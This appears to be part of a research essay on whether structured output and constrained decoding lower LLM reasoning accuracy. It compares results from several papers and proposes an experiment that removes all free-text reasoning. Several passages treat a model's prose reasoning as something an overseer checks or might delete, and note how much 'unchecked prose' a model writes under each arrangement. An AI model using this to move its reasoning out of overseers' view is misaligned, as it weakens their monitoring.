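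Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's unconstrained prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter had also requested JSON, so Kurt had tested the effect of constrained decoding on those tasks rather than the effect of the JSON format. With plain-text prompts for the unconstrained condition, Castillo still found no meaningful loss for Llama. Better prompts had removed most of the disputed losses, but GPT-4o-mini still did worse in constrained JSON on Shuffled Objects, which involves tracking who holds what after a series of swaps. It scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% in constrained JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9%.

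### Ten models and four formats

*The Format Tax* separates the accuracy lost by requesting a format in the prompt from the accuracy lost by enforcing it during decoding. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning benchmarks were MATH-500 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate science) and ZebraLogic (puzzles that require combining clues), and a fourth benchmark tested writing.

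Each model answered in free form, then with a prompt requesting a format, then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. For the open-weight models, requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. The table shows changes from free-form accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks with thinking mode off. Its figures differ slightly from these because they are averaged over several versions of the prompt.

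| Model | Free-form | Format requested | Requested and constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
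| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The losses among open-weight models are too consistent to be due to chance. Of 144 paired comparisons, 76 were statistically significant, and 72 of those were losses. Most were on MATH-500 and ZebraLogic. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so many losses of this size would not reach significance there.

The three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when decoding was unconstrained. Lee and colleagues can't say whether this comes from special training on structured output or from something more general. GPT-5.4-nano lost 15.9 points under constrained decoding. This loss came from the three formats other than JSON, since its constrained JSON scores were close to or above its free-form scores.

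Constrained decoding raised the open-weight models' share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the models more accurate. The scoring gave credit for correct answers even in malformed replies, so valid formatting alone did not raise a model's score.

Five models also scored 5 to 16 points lower on writing, as graded by a judge model, when they had to write in LaTeX. Removing the markup before grading hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the prose itself was worse.

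Lee and colleagues' schemas kept a free-text reasoning field before the answer, so these accuracy losses come from wrapping prose in a format, not from removing it. In the XML version, the model could write text of any length between the reasoning tags, as long as it contained no angle brackets. That rule also bans the "less than" and "greater than" signs, which may account for some of the drop in maths accuracy with the decoder. If an overseer deleted the reasoning field, accuracy might fall by far more than 5.5 points, but these experiments give no way to estimate how much.

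### Shorter replies and changed answers

Lee and colleagues think the format request lowers accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In roughly 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, the structured reply was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong least often when the two replies had similar lengths, and more than 40% of the time when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer.

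When the prompt requested a format, 24.1% of the answers that were right in free form became wrong. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so this is roughly 15 questions in every 100. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 other answers in every 100 must have changed from wrong to right. The models answered each question once, with random sampling, so some answers would also have changed between two free-form attempts. Lee and colleagues do not report how many.

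The accuracy lost under structured output may come from question difficulty rather than from shorter replies. Long free-form replies have more room to shrink, but the questions that get them are probably harder as well. An experimenter could separate the effects of length and difficulty by requiring a minimum length in the reasoning field and checking whether the lost accuracy returns.

### A required reasoning field, used and unused

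In a few cases a structured format improved accuracy, and the reasoning field seems to be why. On ZebraLogic, 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-form replies were quick guesses with no reasoning, whereas the structured formats made the model fill in a reasoning field before answering. When Lee and colleagues excluded the guesses, three of the model's four gains disappeared or became losses.

On ZebraLogic, Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form replies with a table and fill it in before working through the clues. In JSON, it reasoned in the dedicated field first, and its score rose by 6 to 8 points. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also scored higher with structured output. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen pairs of replies from each model in which only the structured reply was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors rather than misread answers.

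However, a free-text field doesn't ensure that a model will reason. With constrained XML, GPT-5.4-nano's replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it began to write placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in an answer field. The grammar accepted them because it checked only that both fields contained text. On MATH-500, the model's score averaged about 59 points below its free-form score of 88.9%. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

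### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, they could do one after the other. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format. In the second, it used its thinking mode before writing the structured reply. The table compares both with a single structured reply with thinking mode off, over 72 combinations of open-weight model, benchmark and format.

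| | Second pass | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 42 | 43 |
| Significantly worse | 2 (3%) | 11 (15%) |
| Average gain reported | 6.8 points | 9.2 points |

Thinking mode appears both stronger and riskier, partly for reasons unrelated to formatting. It raised Qwen3-8B's free-form score on MATH-500 from 84.0% to 91.9%, but lowered Olmo 3 7B's free-form score on ZebraLogic from 69.3% to 51.7%, perhaps because long thinking ran into the 8,192-token limit. Eight of the 11 significant losses were on ZebraLogic. On the writing benchmark, a second pass recovered some of the lost quality, but thinking mode did not reliably help.

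A single call can also do both jobs. In the method of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then does constrained decoding begin. For a question *q*, reasoning *R*, answer *A* and format *F*,

P(*A* | *q*, *F*) = Σ over *R* of P(*A* | *R*, *q*, *F*) × P(*R* | *q*).

The format appears only in the first factor, so it restricts the answer but not the reasoning. If an opening brace is the trigger for applying the format, a brace in the middle of a calculation can cut the reasoning short, so the researchers recommend using the token that normally ends a reply instead.

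Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K with this method, compared with the 48.9% that Nguyen and colleagues list for constrained decoding. But the 48.9% matches the average and spread that Tam and colleagues reported for JSON requested only through the prompt. The 29-point gap therefore appears to reflect differences in the prompt and in how the answer was read, so it shouldn't count as a measurement of how much constrained decoding reduces accuracy.

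Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, have the model write an unrestricted draft, then apply constrained decoding with the draft in the context. They explain the benefit through what they call feasible mass, α, which is the total probability the model gives to the tokens that the grammar allows at a given step. Blocking the rest changes the model's distribution by

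log(1/α).

The distortion adds up over the reply. If a model is about to begin with "Ok" and gives an opening brace a probability of 0.01, forcing the brace adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the total. If the model writes a free-text draft first, the brace is more likely and the distortion is smaller.

On GSM8K, drafting raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 73.9%. Average accuracy across six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

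The paper's example suggests a simpler explanation for some of this. The problem is to find *x* if 3(2*x* − 1) = 81, and the record has a single field for the answer. The correct answer is 14. Without a draft, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. Another likely output, 28, is the value of 2*x*. The model seems to have stopped partway through the algebra because it had nowhere to write the next step. With a one-field record, a draft both makes the braces more likely and gives the model space to write out the steps. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing the model a few solved records instead of a draft, since that would make the braces likely without providing any working.

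### The same prompt with and without a constraint

In October 2026 the researchers behind the trigger-token method returned to the question of whether the decoder does any harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't, under certain conditions. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and let *Z*ₜ be the probability that the model gives to all allowed tokens at step *t* of the correct answer. Then

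P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T).

No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so the constraint can only raise the probability of the correct answer, provided the grammar allows that answer.

Suppose that after working through the bus problem, a model would answer "4" with probability 0.6, "four" with 0.3 and "3" with 0.1. A constraint that allows only digits raises the chance of "4" to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. That is an improvement on the unconstrained accuracy of 60% if "four" is scored as wrong, but a drop from 90% if "four" is accepted.

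Nguyen and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, while Lee and colleagues try to give them credit. This difference helps explain why Nguyen's group reports gains from constrained decoding and Lee's reports a small loss. Only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's unconstrained JSON replies on GSM8K parsed, so it scored 0%, compared with 86.7% in constrained JSON. Even a correct record counted as a failure if it was inside a Markdown code block.

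The proof also holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a constraint on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such a constraint could raise or lower accuracy. When they forced replies to begin with "Let's think step by step", scores generally rose, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

Their results also support the finding that reasoning inside a record lowers accuracy. With constrained decoding in both conditions, nine models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on GSM8K when they reasoned in a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and then wrote JSON. The losses ranged from 0 to 12.4 points.

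Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter in constrained JSON with a "reason" field, although Kurt had earlier got 77% from the same model on the same task with a similar schema. Unlike this prompt, Kurt's included a worked example. Without one, the "reason" field may not have contained any working. In one printed reply to a longer version of the task, a model went through eight names in prose before writing its record, and the "reason" field then only described the procedure. Constrained decoding prevented Llama from writing such prose outside the record.

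### Where the prose goes

The remedies that recover accuracy all let the model write free text outside the structured fields, which makes it hard to tell how much a notes field contributes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the length of the thinking on a question was strongly correlated between free-form and structured replies (0.72), and at most about 3% of the sentences in that thinking mentioned formatting. The models were writing much the same chain of thought in both cases, so removing the reasoning field from the record in that setting might barely reduce accuracy.

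Here is how much prose a model might write under four arrangements, in tokens per question (the numbers are invented):

| Arrangement | Thinking | Draft | Notes field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes field, thinking off | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| No notes field, thinking on | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| No notes field, draft first | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| No free text anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who moves from the first arrangement to the second gets a tidier record, and accuracy may even rise. But the model also writes six times as much unchecked prose, which only the last arrangement removes.

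### A fair test of removal

A fair test would compare two conditions that differ only in free text. In both, the model writes formal steps that a checker can read, then an answer. One condition adds a prose field before the steps. The other allows no free text anywhere, including thinking, drafts, comments and notes, and uses only neutral names. The answer also needs a narrow type, because a string can hold a paragraph. Nguyen and colleagues allowed any string as the answer when they enforced only the format.

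A third condition, with neither prose nor steps, shows what the steps are worth:

cost of removing prose = accuracy(prose and steps) − accuracy(steps only)

value of the formal steps = accuracy(steps only) − accuracy(answer only).

The steps-only condition must allow as many steps as the problem needs, or the comparison will measure the effect of a length limit. The model should have had equal practice in both formats. Constrained decoding should enforce the format in every condition, and the scoring should be the same throughout. The experiment should also include a filler control, and malformed replies should be reported separately.

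Several published results come close to the answer-only condition. Tam and colleagues created a similar condition by accident when JSON mode put the answer first, though their prompt was also poor. Other examples are Reddy and colleagues' one-field example, the no-reasoning condition in *Broken Chains*, and the grammar-only baseline for CRANE. All of these remove most or all of the intermediate steps along with the prose, so a format with good formal steps probably loses less accuracy than these results suggest.

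Fewer results come close to the steps-only condition. The closest are PAL's programs with single-letter names and no comments, and the *KG2Code* model trained without comments, but in both cases the model could still write free text in strings. Ramji and colleagues blocked all free text before the answer, but no checker could enforce a meaning for the symbols. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze-solving models wrote checkable steps, but they were not compared with a version that used prose.
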